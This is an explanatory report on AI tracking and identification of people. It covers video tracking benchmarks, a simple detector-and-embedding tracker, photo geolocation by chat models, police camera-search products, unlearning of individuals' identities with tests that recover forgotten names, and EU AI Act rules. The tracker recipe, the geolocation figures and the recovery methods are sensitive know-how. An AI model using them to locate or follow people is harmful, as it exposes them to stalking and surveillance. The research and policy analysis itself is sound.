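Cao and colleagues also built a system called STEMO-Track around the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. It divides the video into 15-second pieces, has the model list the people and objects in each piece and their states, and links the entries into one record per target. The model then answers from the relevant records and some of the frames. The system scored 78.4% on identity and 77.1% over all the main questions. Gemini 3 Flash on its own scored 48.7% over all the main questions.

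The system's gain owes little to the fact that it processed more frames. At 60 frames per piece, it processed about 730 frames of a typical video, while the models tested on their own got 64. But with only eight frames per piece, or about 100 in all, it still answered 74.9% of the main questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash could evidently extract much of the information it needed from the frames but did not keep it in order without written records.

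The targets in the other benchmark, VSTAT, are mostly objects. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,500 questions about 834 clips, more than half of them computer-generated. Viewers have to follow a cup in a shell game, count how often a die lands on one face, or say which basketball player took each shot. No question can be answered from a single frame. People scored 90.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 44%, only modestly better than always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

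Yu and colleagues tested whether Gemini was missing quick events because it samples only one frame per second. Slowing five-second clips down fivefold raised its score only from 51.4% to 53.6%. They also replaced the video in three simple tasks with a written account of each event. The models solved these tasks perfectly from text, but did no better than guessing from video once a clip passed ten seconds, so their weakness on these tasks was mainly in seeing what happened. STEMO-Track's gain suggests that models also have trouble keeping track of what they have seen, because the same model made the written records from the same video. The two benchmarks used different videos and questions, so models may well have both weaknesses.

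In one failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost track of players' identities in a volleyball clip where they wore identical uniforms. It correctly detected each touch of the ball but made up a new shirt number for the player each time, even when the same player touched it repeatedly. Most of the failures that Yu and colleagues examined were either errors of this kind or misread events.

### Models trained to track

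Some systems with "track" in their names were trained specifically for tracking, so their scores are weak evidence of unintended abilities. *QTrack* (Ashraf, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), for example, used reinforcement learning to reward a 3-billion-parameter model for drawing boxes in the right places and moving them in the right direction. Its test clips come from seven tracking datasets, which mostly show pedestrians, dancers and athletes, though one shows ants. The model receives a box around each target in the first frame and has to draw the boxes in later frames.

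QTrack's boxes were off by 45 pixels on average. Among general models without this training, Gemma 3 27B was off by 58 pixels, GPT-5.2 by 94 and Qwen3-VL-8B by 96. General models can therefore roughly follow a marked target, but these clips had only five or six frames, and nobody left the scene and came back.

A longer test used four dance clips of 50 frames each, with similar-looking people who often blocked one another from view. Its identity score, IDF1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model labels each person's box with the right identity throughout the clip. QTrack scored 0.35 and the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.33, though Qwen made 18 identity switches to QTrack's 21. Four clips are too few to rank the models, but both scores are low for a few seconds of video.

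*VPTracker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used much more training on the task, fine-tuning the general model Qwen3-VL-4B on a million tracking examples. For each frame, the model receives an image of the target cropped from the first frame, a description such as "the girl with yellow long hair", and the new frame with a rectangle drawn around the target's last position. If the target isn't in the rectangle, the model searches the rest of the frame.

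The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B scored 64.9 on TNL2K, a test of 700 videos, where the best earlier tracker in the comparison scored 63.1. Without the rectangle it still scored 64.3, so it could find most targets again from their appearance and description alone. The training took about eight hours on eight high-end graphics processors, which a small company could afford. The paper gives no score for the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the ability was already there.

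LLMTrack, presented in *Generative Semantic Multi-Object Tracking* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses its language model to describe what the targets are doing, not to track them. The detector Grounding DINO finds the targets, and an existing rule called Byte links them from frame to frame. Liao and colleagues divided the work this way partly because chat models tend to break one person's track into several identities when applied to a video frame by frame.

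### A detector, an encoder and a linking rule

A similar arrangement could turn an ordinary vision encoder into a tracker without any training. A detector draws a box around every person in each new frame, and the encoder computes an embedding for each box. The program then scores every possible link between an existing track and a new box:

score = w × overlap + (1 − w) × cosine similarity

Overlap is the area the new box shares with the track's predicted box, divided by the total area the two cover. The program picks the set of links with the highest total score, with at most one box per track. It keeps an unmatched track for a few seconds in case the person reappears.

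Suppose that Anna and Ben slow down as they cross paths on a pavement, so that each person's new box overlaps their own predicted position by 0.5 and the other's by 0.6. By position alone, the program would swap them, since 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.5 + 0.5. Now suppose that each new picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the same person's earlier picture and 0.6 to the other's. With w = 0.5, each correct link scores 0.70 and each wrong one 0.60, so the program links both correctly. If they wear the same uniform and all four similarities are 0.9, the correct links still score 0.70 but the wrong ones score 0.75, so the program swaps them.

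The encoder is needed only when position doesn't show which person is which, so even a fairly weak one can help. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, CLIP as released was fairly good at finding the same person within a short clip without using position, though it was given accurate outlines rather than a detector's boxes.

STEMO-Track comes closest to a measured test of a general model with a simple linking rule, though it links written descriptions rather than embeddings. Its rule compares two entries' appearance and position, rejects links across too long a gap, and allows only one match for each target. When Cao and colleagues replaced this rule with a language model that summarised the entries, accuracy on the main questions fell from 77.1% to 76.7% with Gemini and from 74.0% to 62.7% with a version built on Qwen models. However, these scores measure answers to questions, not the accuracy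 of the tracks. A direct test would run the same detector and rule on standard pedestrian footage, with and without CLIP's embeddings, and count the identity switches.

When two cameras share no view, a tracking program can't use overlap to match people between them. It has only the embeddings and the time a person would need to walk from one camera to the other, and encoders not trained for re-ID have mostly done badly at it on street footage. So a tracker built from general-purpose parts can probably follow someone across a square in one camera's view, but it will often lose them between cameras unless very few people could have made the walk in that time.

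### Working out where a photograph was taken

The operator of a fixed camera knows its location and needs to recognize the people it records, whereas a stalker looking at a social media account already knows whose pictures they are and needs to find out where they were taken. A general model that can work out the location helps the stalker follow that person without matching faces or clothes.

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide* (2026) warns about this use. It came out of a project with three universities, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports the researchers' tests in full. They removed the location data from photographs and asked 25 models for coordinates. GPT-4.1 did best, placing 61% of pictures that resembled social media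 posts within 1 km. About 85% of the pictures in that collection contain text, such as a shop sign, which makes them easier to locate. GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% of street views from around the world within 100 km.

All 25 models' scores on the collection are whole percentages, which suggests that the test used only about 100 of its 1,000 pictures. If so, the true figure behind the 61% could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 71%.

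Newer tests cover later models. In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2,524 street-level pictures from places where people had checked in on Foursquare, and IM2GPS3K, a set of 3,000 holiday and outdoor Flickr pictures that Grainge and colleagues also used. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested a multi-step reasoning method on its own collection. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model placed within a given distance.

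| Photographs | Model | 500 m | 1 km | 2 km | 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS3K | GPT-4.1 | – | 19.1 | – | – |
| IM2GPS3K | GPT-5.5 | 19.2 | – | 35.4 | 56.5 |
| Foursquare check-ins | GPT-5.5 | 5.3 | – | 13.2 | 39.4 |
| Foursquare check-ins | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 | – | 17.0 | 57.5 |
| Foursquare check-ins | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.9 | – | 23.3 | 54.7 |
| *Not Where You Think*'s collection | Gemini 3 Flash with the reasoning method | – | 25.7 | – | 58.5 |

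On IM2GPS3K, GPT-5.5 placed as many pictures within 500 m as GPT-4.1 had placed within 1 km. But progress has not been steady. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that in a test by the investigative group Bellingcat, two versions of GPT-5 did worse than older OpenAI models and mistook a beach in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, for one in France.

Models can do better when they can look around. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash moved through a street scene before answering, and its median error was 5 km. The human reference was 996 km. Experts are much harder to beat. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave 23 models 42 rounds from the world championships of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street view comes from. The score for an error of d kilometres is

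S = 5,000 × exp(−10d / 14,917)

Claude Opus 4.8 came first among the models with an average of 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. The finalists had only a minute to play, but they had a map to mark and the models didn't.

Many of the models' low averages came from missing answers. Across all 23 models, nearly 46% of championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. On another set of 80 places, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the places it gave an answer for. A model with a low score may therefore still be good at locating places, just as a model that refuses to compare faces may still be good at matching them.

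Errors about places also don't add up as errors in a chain of handovers do, because a wrong guess about one photograph doesn't spoil the next. If a model places each picture within 1 km with a probability of 25.7%, and the errors are independent, the chance that it places at least one of ten that closely is

1 − 0.743¹⁰ = 0.95

The stalker wouldn't know which guess was right, but several guesses in the same neighbourhood would be a strong hint. Ten pictures of the same featureless bedroom would help much less than this formula suggests.

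### Camera searches by description

Police and private security teams already search footage for people by appearance. Veritone designed its Track software for this. Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale* reports that Track began as a tool for tracking people and that the company added vehicles later. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that the operator chooses from attributes such as body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, but can't search by skin colour. BGR's *Scary New AI Can Track You In Surveillance Videos* describes a demonstration in which the investigator chose a backpack and a grey long-sleeved top, then picked out the right people from the software's list of possible matches.

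Futurism, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that Track had 400 customers. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* says they include local police forces, universities and federal prosecutors. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database reports that the American Civil Liberties Union called Track the first non-biometric tracking system it had seen used at scale in the United States.

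Flock Safety runs a network of number-plate cameras whose data thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search, according to Fortune (2026). When Flock Safety (2025) launched its search tool, FreeForm, it presented the tool as a way to find vehicles from plain-language descriptions such as "blue SUV with a racing stripe". Police then used it to look for people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of such searches, including "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and some that named the person's race. Flock now promotes this use. Its article *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026) recommends FreeForm to hospitals whose guards have only "a clothing detail" to go on.

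A third company, Verkada, sells a camera search for people and vehicles. According to its user guide, the search uses large language and vision models, and customers can type a description or upload a picture. Uploading a picture of a person to find more footage of them is effectively re-ID.

| Product | Original target | What the operator supplies | Likely type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veritone Track | People | Attributes from a list | Specialised attribute classifiers |
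| Flock FreeForm | Vehicles | A description in plain language | General image-text model |
| Verkada's search | People and vehicles | A description or a picture | General language and vision models |

The last column is partly inference. A fixed list of attributes suits classifiers trained for each attribute, while a search that accepts any phrase needs a model trained on a wide range of captions, such as CLIP. Only Verkada's guide describes its models directly, and the company may have trained those models further on footage of people.

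A description can't single out one person, but it may be enough to track someone whose recent location is known. Suppose that one person in 200 has a backpack and a grey long-sleeved top. In footage of 10,000 people, a perfect search for that description would return about 50. If the operator knows where the suspect was ten minutes earlier, and only 100 people have passed the nearby cameras since then, the same search would return the suspect and, on average, one stranger for every two searches. By repeating this from camera to camera, the operator can track the suspect by hand, even if the software can't tell apart two people in grey tops.

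## Can a model be made to forget particular people?

People who find that a chat model can name them from a photograph may ask its developer to make the model forget them, perhaps under a legal right to erasure. Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so researchers try to remove the information from the trained model instead, a process called unlearning. They divide the data into a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before.

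The methods in this research remove chosen individuals from a model and leave everybody else as recognisable as before. A model that has forgotten three politicians may still match two photographs of a stranger. It may even match two photographs of one of the politicians, because matching doesn't require a name. The confusion loss is instead meant to stop a model from matching anybody.

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Damnatio Memoriae*, point out that researchers use "unlearning" for two aims. One is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on a person's data, and the other is a model made to perform badly on that person. Achieving the first is enough to prevent a model from naming someone, since it can't supply a name that never appeared with the face in its training data, but it isn't enough to prevent the model from matching photos of them, because a good face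 recogniser also matches people who were never in its training data.

### How the methods work

A chat model learns who somebody is from questions paired with correct answers, such as a photograph with "Who is this?" and the person's name. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Each step of gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set, making the correct answers less likely.

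The method has no natural stopping point. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.001 raises the loss from 0.1 to 6.9, and lowering it further to 0.000001 raises the loss to 13.8. The later steps have almost no benefit because the model has already stopped giving the answer, but they still change parameters that it also uses for other people. One common remedy, gradient difference, is to continue ordinary training on the retain set at the same time.

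Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, give the loss for one forgotten answer as

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p_ref))

where p_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the same answer, σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and β controls how quickly the push fades. Differentiating with respect to log p gives the strength of the push:

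2σ(β log(p/p_ref))

The push is always 1 in gradient ascent. In NPO with β = 0.4, the value used in Sun and colleagues' experiments, it is 1 when p equals p_ref, 0.12 when p is a thousandth of p_ref, and 0.008 when p is a millionth of p_ref.

Other methods limit the damage by changing only some of the parameters. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, describe two of them. MMUnlearner estimates how important each parameter is for the people to be forgotten and how important it is for everything else. It then updates only the parameters with a high ratio of the first to the second:

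θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L)

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and ∇L for the gradient of the unlearning loss. The mask m is 1 for selected parameters and 0 for all others, so multiplying by it entry by entry (⊙) leaves the unselected parameters unchanged. SLUG selects a single layer, computes the gradient once and searches for a suitable step size. Both methods work only if the knowledge about a person is stored largely in parameters that the model doesn't need for other people.

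*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing the language model mainly teaches it not to print a name, while the vision encoder still distinguishes the face. Its method, HFRU, retrains only the vision encoder, in two stages.

In the first stage, the original model writes a caption for each picture in the forget set. The program replaces the person's name with a term from the retain set and trains the encoder on these false captions. This breaks the link between the face and the name, but it also makes the model invent answers. After this stage alone, 86.7% of the answers in the face test were unrelated to the picture.

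The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model gives five answers to each question, and the program scores them. An answer about a forgotten person loses points if it contains the name and gains points if it uses a correct but broader term, such as "animal" for a dog. An answer about a retained person gains a point if it contains a retained name. The program then adjusts each score by subtracting the average of the five and dividing by their standard deviation. If the scores are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the adjusted scores are −1.07, −1.07, 0.27, 0.27 and 1.60. Training makes answers with positive adjusted scores more likely and the others less likely.

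Jia and colleagues tested the methods on three celebrities. After gradient ascent, the model never named them, but it still answered "yes" 94.7% of the time when asked whether a picture showed a particular one of them. After HFRU, it named them in 0.3% of cases and answered "yes" in 3.7%. This supports the argument for changing the encoder. However, when the same five researchers ran gradient ascent for Lin and colleagues' paper, using the same model and source of pictures, the model answered "yes" for almost nobody, even the people it was supposed to keep recognizing. The effect of gradient ascent evidently depends heavily on the training settings.

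### Sixty invented people

After a deletion request, a developer could check whether a model has forgotten someone by asking it the questions it was trained on. Sun and colleagues built IDUnlearn-Bench, published in September 2026, to find out what such a check would miss. Its 60 people are synthetic, so the researchers know what each model has learned about them and expose nobody's real data. Each person has 25 attributes, such as an ID number and a nationality, and about 24 images, including six of the face, four fingerprints and various documents.

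The researchers fine-tuned six open models on 10,050 direct questions about these people. They then applied the unlearning methods to one person or five, and tested the results with 4,860 probes, 81 per person. The probes cover four ways of reaching a person:

- Recall: give a fact about the person from their name, face or fingerprint.
- Identification: name the person from a fact, a document or a picture.
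- Linking: confirm that two pieces of evidence belong to the same person.
- Reconstruction: combine clues, for example to work out who the person's friend is.

The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly when five people were targeted for removal. The first four columns of figures are for those five, and the last is for the 55 others. R2MU, which was designed for text-only models, scrambles the model's internal representations.

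| Model | Recall | Identification | Linking | Reconstruction | Recall, retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the 60 people | 10.5 | 20.9 | 0 | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| After learning them | 98.6 | 70.0 | 100 | 71.1 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 86.7 | 62.7 | 100 | 64.4 | 99.4 |
| NPO | 97.1 | 70.0 | 100 | 68.9 | 100 |
| MMUnlearner, language part | 44.8 | 49.1 | 100 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| MMUnlearner, vision part | 50.5 | 55.5 | 100 | 48.9 | 89.8 |
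| R2MU | 12.4 | 20.9 | 0 | 24.4 | 9.1 |

MMUnlearner, applied to the language part of the model, cut recall from 98.57% to 44.76% with little harm to performance on the retained people. But reconstruction was 75.56%, slightly higher than before unlearning, though the difference is only two questions out of 45. R2MU returned the model almost exactly to its state before it had learned about anyone, so the model forgot the 55 others as well.

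The reconstruction result may overstate how much information about the forgotten people was left in the model. If a retained person's records mention a friendship with a forgotten person, a model that keeps those records correctly can still answer questions about the friendship. To remove that information, a developer would have to delete part of the retained person's data.

Forgetting could also work in only one direction. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of a person and a fact where the model could originally recall either one from the other. After MMUnlearner had changed the language part of Qwen3-VL-4B, the model could still name the person from the fact for all of these pairs, but could give the fact from the person for only 40%. The pattern was reversed with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which never named the person from the fact but gave the fact from the person for 20% of the pairs.

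A model can answer a question about someone correctly without remembering them. Across the valid MMUnlearner runs, the models still gave the forgotten person's medication by at least one route in 98.7% of cases, but the ID number in only 30.7%. The recorded medication is "None" for 41 of the 60 people, so a model can get it right by guessing. An ID number is almost impossible to guess, so a correct one is much better evidence of memory.

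The fine-tuning had left the vision encoder unchanged, so whatever the models learned about the 60 people was in the language part. Yet on Qwen3-VL-8B, the version of MMUnlearner that should change only the vision encoder cut recall to 19.5%. A third of the recall questions contain no picture, so they don't use the encoder. If the model had still answered those as before, recall could not have fallen below about 32%, so the update probably changed more than the encoder.

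### Does forgetting strengthen the link between two pictures?

Sun and colleagues also claim that unlearning can reduce one privacy risk while making another worse. On Qwen3-VL-2B, MMUnlearner's language version cut recall from 98.6% to 40.0%, but the linking score rose from 42.5% to 92.5%. If that rise meant the model had become better at recognising that two pictures show the same forgotten person, a deletion request could make that person easier to track.

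The correct answer to every linking question is "yes". There are eight questions per person, so the score rose from 17 to 37 "yes" answers out of 40. On the retained people, whom the method was not supposed to affect, it rose from 34.1% to 73.6%. A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would produce both increases. Sun and colleagues warn that the score doesn't measure accuracy at telling people apart. They exclude LLaVA-1.5 from their conclusions about linking because the 7-billion-parameter version said "yes" to all 480 questions before it had learned about anyone.

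The results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model support the claim better. The linking score rose from 65.0% to 77.5% for the forgotten people but fell from 52.3% to 30.2% for the retained ones, and a general drift towards "yes" can't explain both changes. However, the increase is five answers out of 40, and MMUnlearner's other two versions lowered the score for the forgotten people on the same model to 35% and 10%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, that score was already 100% and couldn't rise.

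A low linking score is just as hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" to none of the linking questions, a quarter of which compare two images of the same person's face or fingerprint. Yet it accepted most genuine face pairs in one of Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues' near-infrared tests, which used similarity ratings. Adding an equal number of pairs from different people would resolve much of this ambiguity. If a model says "yes" to 92.5% of genuine pairs and 90% of impostor pairs, unlearning has made it more likely to say "yes" whether or not the pair matches, and has barely strengthened any link.

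### Bringing back forgotten celebrities

Lin and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether names come back after a model is made to forget them. They chose ten celebrities whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually recognised, with 500 pictures of each, and applied 13 methods to make it forget three and keep seven. They then tried to recover the names in three ways. The first added to the question a sentence about the person's career that didn't identify them. The second briefly retrained the model on some of the forgotten people's pictures, using the original model's answers as labels. The third retrained it in the same way on unrelated pictures.

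The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the model named the right person. The second column covers the seven retained people, and the others cover the three forgotten ones. RAZOR is another method that edits selected parts of the model.

| Method | Retained people | Forgotten people | With a hint | After retraining on 1% of their pictures | After retraining on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
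| None | 81.1 | 77.3 | 89.7 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.7 |
| NPO | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SLUG | 21.3 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 87.0 | 97.0 |
| RAZOR | 40.3 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 78.3 | 95.0 |
| MMUnlearner | 86.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.3 |
| HFRU | 99.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 96.7 |

Gradient ascent and NPO look robust to retraining only because they damaged the model so badly that it could no longer name the retained people either. Of the methods that left the model usable, MMUnlearner resisted retraining best. After MMUnlearner, the model never named the forgotten people when asked who they were, but it answered "yes" for 41% of their pictures when the question supplied the right name, compared with 4% after HFRU.

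These questions have the same flaw as the linking questions. The correct answer is always "yes", so the test can't show how often the untreated model, which answered "yes" 98% of the time, would have agreed to a wrong name. HFRU's result is more convincing because the model answered "yes" for 99.4% of the retained people and 4% of the forgotten ones, and a general habit of answering "yes" or "no" could not produce that difference.

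The hints are weaker evidence of hidden memory than they first appear, because they also raised the untreated model's score by 12 points. Knowing someone's profession narrows down the candidates. The score rose by only 9 points with RAZOR, but by 28 with SLUG and 33 with RMU, a method that disrupts internal representations. Showing the model the same hint with a picture of somebody else would reveal how often it guesses the name from the hint alone.

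Retraining had a much larger effect. After retraining on 1% of the pictures, the SLUG model named the forgotten people in 87.0% of pictures, up from 4.3%. That 1% is about a dozen pictures, or four per person, if Lin and colleagues drew them from the training part of their dataset. Retraining on up to 1,000 unrelated pictures did not bring the names back, so further training alone isn't enough to restore them.

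Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that many methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. That is probably right for SLUG, but 87.0% is higher than the untreated model's 77.3%, so the retraining must also have taught the model something new. A model that is good at distinguishing faces might learn three unfamiliar people from four pictures each. The study lacks a comparison in which the original model is retrained on four pictures each of three people it has never been able to name. If it then named them in 80% of new pictures, quick recovery would be weak evidence that the old knowledge had survived.

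With HFRU, the forgotten people's score stayed below 16% until the share of pictures used for retraining reached some point between 10% and 25%. It then jumped to 96.7%, while the score for retained people fell to 47.0%, so retraining on that scale restored the names but also damaged the model.

### Stopping a face from matching

Removing a name does not help someone who fears that software will match two pictures of them. Öztürk and colleagues studied this problem by training a specialised face recogniser on 100,000 people, then trying to stop it from matching 1,000 others. The training data contained no pictures of those 1,000 people, so there was nothing to delete. At a 0.01% false match rate, the network still accepted 91.2% of their genuine pairs (two pictures of the same person).

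They compared several ways of retraining it. Hard dispersion, an earlier method, takes each picture of a chosen person, finds the most similar other picture of the same person and pushes the two embeddings apart. The researchers' own method, the orthonormal frame, gives every picture a separate target direction, nearly at right angles to all the other targets, and minimises

the average of 1 − f(xᵢ) · Uᵢ

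where f(xᵢ) is the embedding of picture i and Uᵢ its target, both of length 1. With three-number embeddings, one photograph of a woman might have the target (1, 0, 0) and another (0, 1, 0). If training succeeds, their cosine similarity is 0, which is typical of two strangers.

For each person, the researchers used 80% of the pictures for this training and kept the rest for testing. The table gives true match rates. The last column covers people the network was not trained to forget. For that column, the researchers compared single pictures with averages of several, which makes matching easier.

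| Method | Two training pictures, 0.01% false matches | Two new pictures, 0.01% | Two new pictures, 1% | Other people, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Hard dispersion | 9.7 | 12.8 | 33.0 | 98.0 |
| Orthonormal frame | 0 | 10.6 | 38.0 | 95.2 |

The orthonormal frame worked perfectly on pictures it had trained on but much less well on new ones, and a person's next appearance on camera is always a new picture. At the strict threshold, comparisons between a training picture and a new one succeeded only 0.5% of the time, so a photograph already in a database would rarely match a later sighting, though two later sightings would match each other more often.

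Older databases can undo part of the protection, because many systems store one template per person, made by averaging the embeddings of several pictures. When Öztürk and colleagues built such templates from pictures they knew showed the same forgotten person, the share of new pictures that matched rose from 1% to 27% for the orthonormal frame, at a 0.1% false match rate. For another of their methods, it rose from 12% to 95%. A company that receives a deletion request would therefore have to delete its stored templates as well as change the network.

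Hard dispersion can cause a different problem by making the network confuse forgotten people with one another. At the threshold that should accept 0.01% of impostor pairs, the network accepted 1.2% of pairs showing two different forgotten people, at least on the training pictures. Somebody who asked a company to forget their face could therefore become more likely to be mistaken for someone else who had asked the same. With the orthonormal frame, the acceptance rate for these pairs stayed at about zero.

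All these methods need labelled pictures of each person to be forgotten, so they can't protect a passer-by the developer has never heard of. Nobody seems to have tried them on a general vision-language model's ability to match people. In the closest test, *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) also scattered embeddings, to make CLIP forget ten categories of ImageNet pictures. CLIP's accuracy fell from 54.2% to zero on those categories and from 55.8% to 55.0% on the others.

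### What would count as proof

Ha and colleagues compared unlearning in a face classifier with the more computationally demanding option of retraining it from scratch without the people to be forgotten. A network retrained without 500 people could not name any of them, because it had no labels for them. But once it had a few example pictures of each person, it recognised 78.9% of their pictures. After the researchers' own unlearning method, which scatters the chosen people's embeddings, the network recognised only 7.1% in the same test. That test used pictures the method had trained on, so the figure for new pictures could well be higher, as it was for Öztürk and colleagues.

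Retraining from scratch is therefore a good standard for removing someone's data, but not for removing a model's ability to recognise them. To prove that a model has forgotten someone, a developer first has to state which of the two they claim to have removed.

To show that a model retains nothing it learned from a person's data, researchers should compare it with a model that never had the data. Sun and colleagues' test allows this comparison because it uses invented people, about whom the model had no information before fine-tuning. The target is therefore the model's score before fine-tuning, not zero. Before learning about the five people, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 62.2% of the reconstruction questions correctly by guessing or using the clues. After unlearning with MMUnlearner's vision version, it answered 13.3% correctly, but its recall was still almost twice what it had been before fine-tuning.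 Unlearning had made the model miss questions it could answer without the data, while leaving some of the facts it had learned.

To test unlearning on real people, a developer could recruit volunteers and train two copies of a small model, one with the volunteers' captioned pictures and one without. After unlearning, the first copy should do no better than the second on questions in either direction, with or without hints. It should also need as many pictures as the second copy to learn the volunteers' names.

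A claim that the model can't match a person has to be tested on photographs taken after the unlearning. Öztürk and colleagues distinguish weak forgetting, in which genuine pairs score below the threshold, from strong forgetting, in which they score the same as pairs of strangers. Weak forgetting can fail as soon as somebody lowers the threshold. They measured how far, on average, the genuine scores would have to move to coincide with the strangers' scores. The orthonormal frame reduced this distance from 0.48 to 0.006 for training pictures, which is nearly strong forgetting, but only to 0.11 for new ones. In a chat model, the same test would have to cover the encoder's embeddings as well as the answers.

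No finite set of questions can prove that a model retains nothing about a person. If a model failed all 81 of IDUnlearn-Bench's probes for someone, its true success rate on such questions could still be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence, assuming the probes are independent). The result would also cover only the kinds of question in the benchmark, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't certify removal. The result also wouldn't apply to copies of an open model that people had downloaded before the deletion request.

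## Whether rules should target the ability or its use

Developers can't yet show that they have removed a model's ability to match people, so lawmakers have to choose between regulating the models that have that ability and regulating the people who use it.

A rule on use doesn't restrict a general model until somebody identifies people with it. The main argument for this approach is that the harm depends on who is searching for whom, since the same encoder can find a stolen bicycle, sort holiday photographs or track down a stalker's victim. If a model has a false match rate of 0.1%, an employer who uses it to check which of 200 employees attended a protest would get an average of 0.2 false matches, while a search of a million passers-by would return about 1,000. The model is therefore a real threat to the employees but nearly useless for searching the crowd. A rule on use can forbid the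 employer's search while allowing the search for the bicycle.

A rule on ability would require tests before release. The argument for it is that developers rarely look for an ability they never intended, and customers may not discover it until they search for a person. Once a model's parameters are public, nobody can withdraw them. Nguyen and colleagues want the checks made before and after a system goes on sale to include clear benchmarks for detecting such abilities. The provider is in the best position to run these tests, because outsiders often can't see a closed model's embeddings or probabilities.

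The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, uses both approaches. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. Almost all of the Act's rules on identifying people are among the rules for AI systems.

### What the AI Act bans

Three of the Act's bans concern faces and bodies. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that they have applied since 2 February 2025.

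The first, in *Article 5*, covers AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". CLIP's 400 million training pictures include faces, but OpenAI collected them to train the model on them and their captions, so the collection is probably not a face recognition database in this sense. Someone who scraped faces from the web and made them searchable with CLIP would be building one.

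The second ban covers systems that use a person's biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. DATUREX's *Recital 30*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, lists race, religious belief, political opinions and sexual orientation among these attributes. Sorting lawfully acquired pictures by hair or eye colour remains legal. This ban also depends on use, so CLIP isn't illegal just because Sony and colleagues' simple classifier inferred ethnicity from its embeddings with about 94% accuracy.

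The third ban stops police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) summarises its three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate or identify suspects in listed serious crimes.

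In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The two bans have been in force since 2 December. Their wording is closer to a rule on ability than the scraping ban's. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, the first covers any system "that generates or manipulates" intimate images of this kind, whereas the scraping ban covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose".

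Copying that wording for re-ID would be difficult. An image generator produces the forbidden picture itself, so its developer can test for and block it. An encoder produces the same kind of embedding for a person as for a bicycle, and the identification happens later, when somebody compares two embeddings.

### Identification as a high-risk use

Remote biometric identification that the Act doesn't ban is classed as high-risk, including identification by private companies and searches of recorded footage. Under the Commission's draft, the system's purpose must be biometric identification, the person must not be actively involved, and the system must compare the person's biometric data with a reference database. An airport gate that checks a traveller's face against their own passport is therefore outside the class.

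Under the European Commission's interpretation, re-ID can meet the third condition even though it starts from one picture and no name. The Commission considers that a template made from a single picture of a suspect can count as a reference database, and it accepts that a search can target a specific person whose name nobody knows.

Police who use such a system on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. They don't need authorisation to search for a missing person or a victim, or to first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence.

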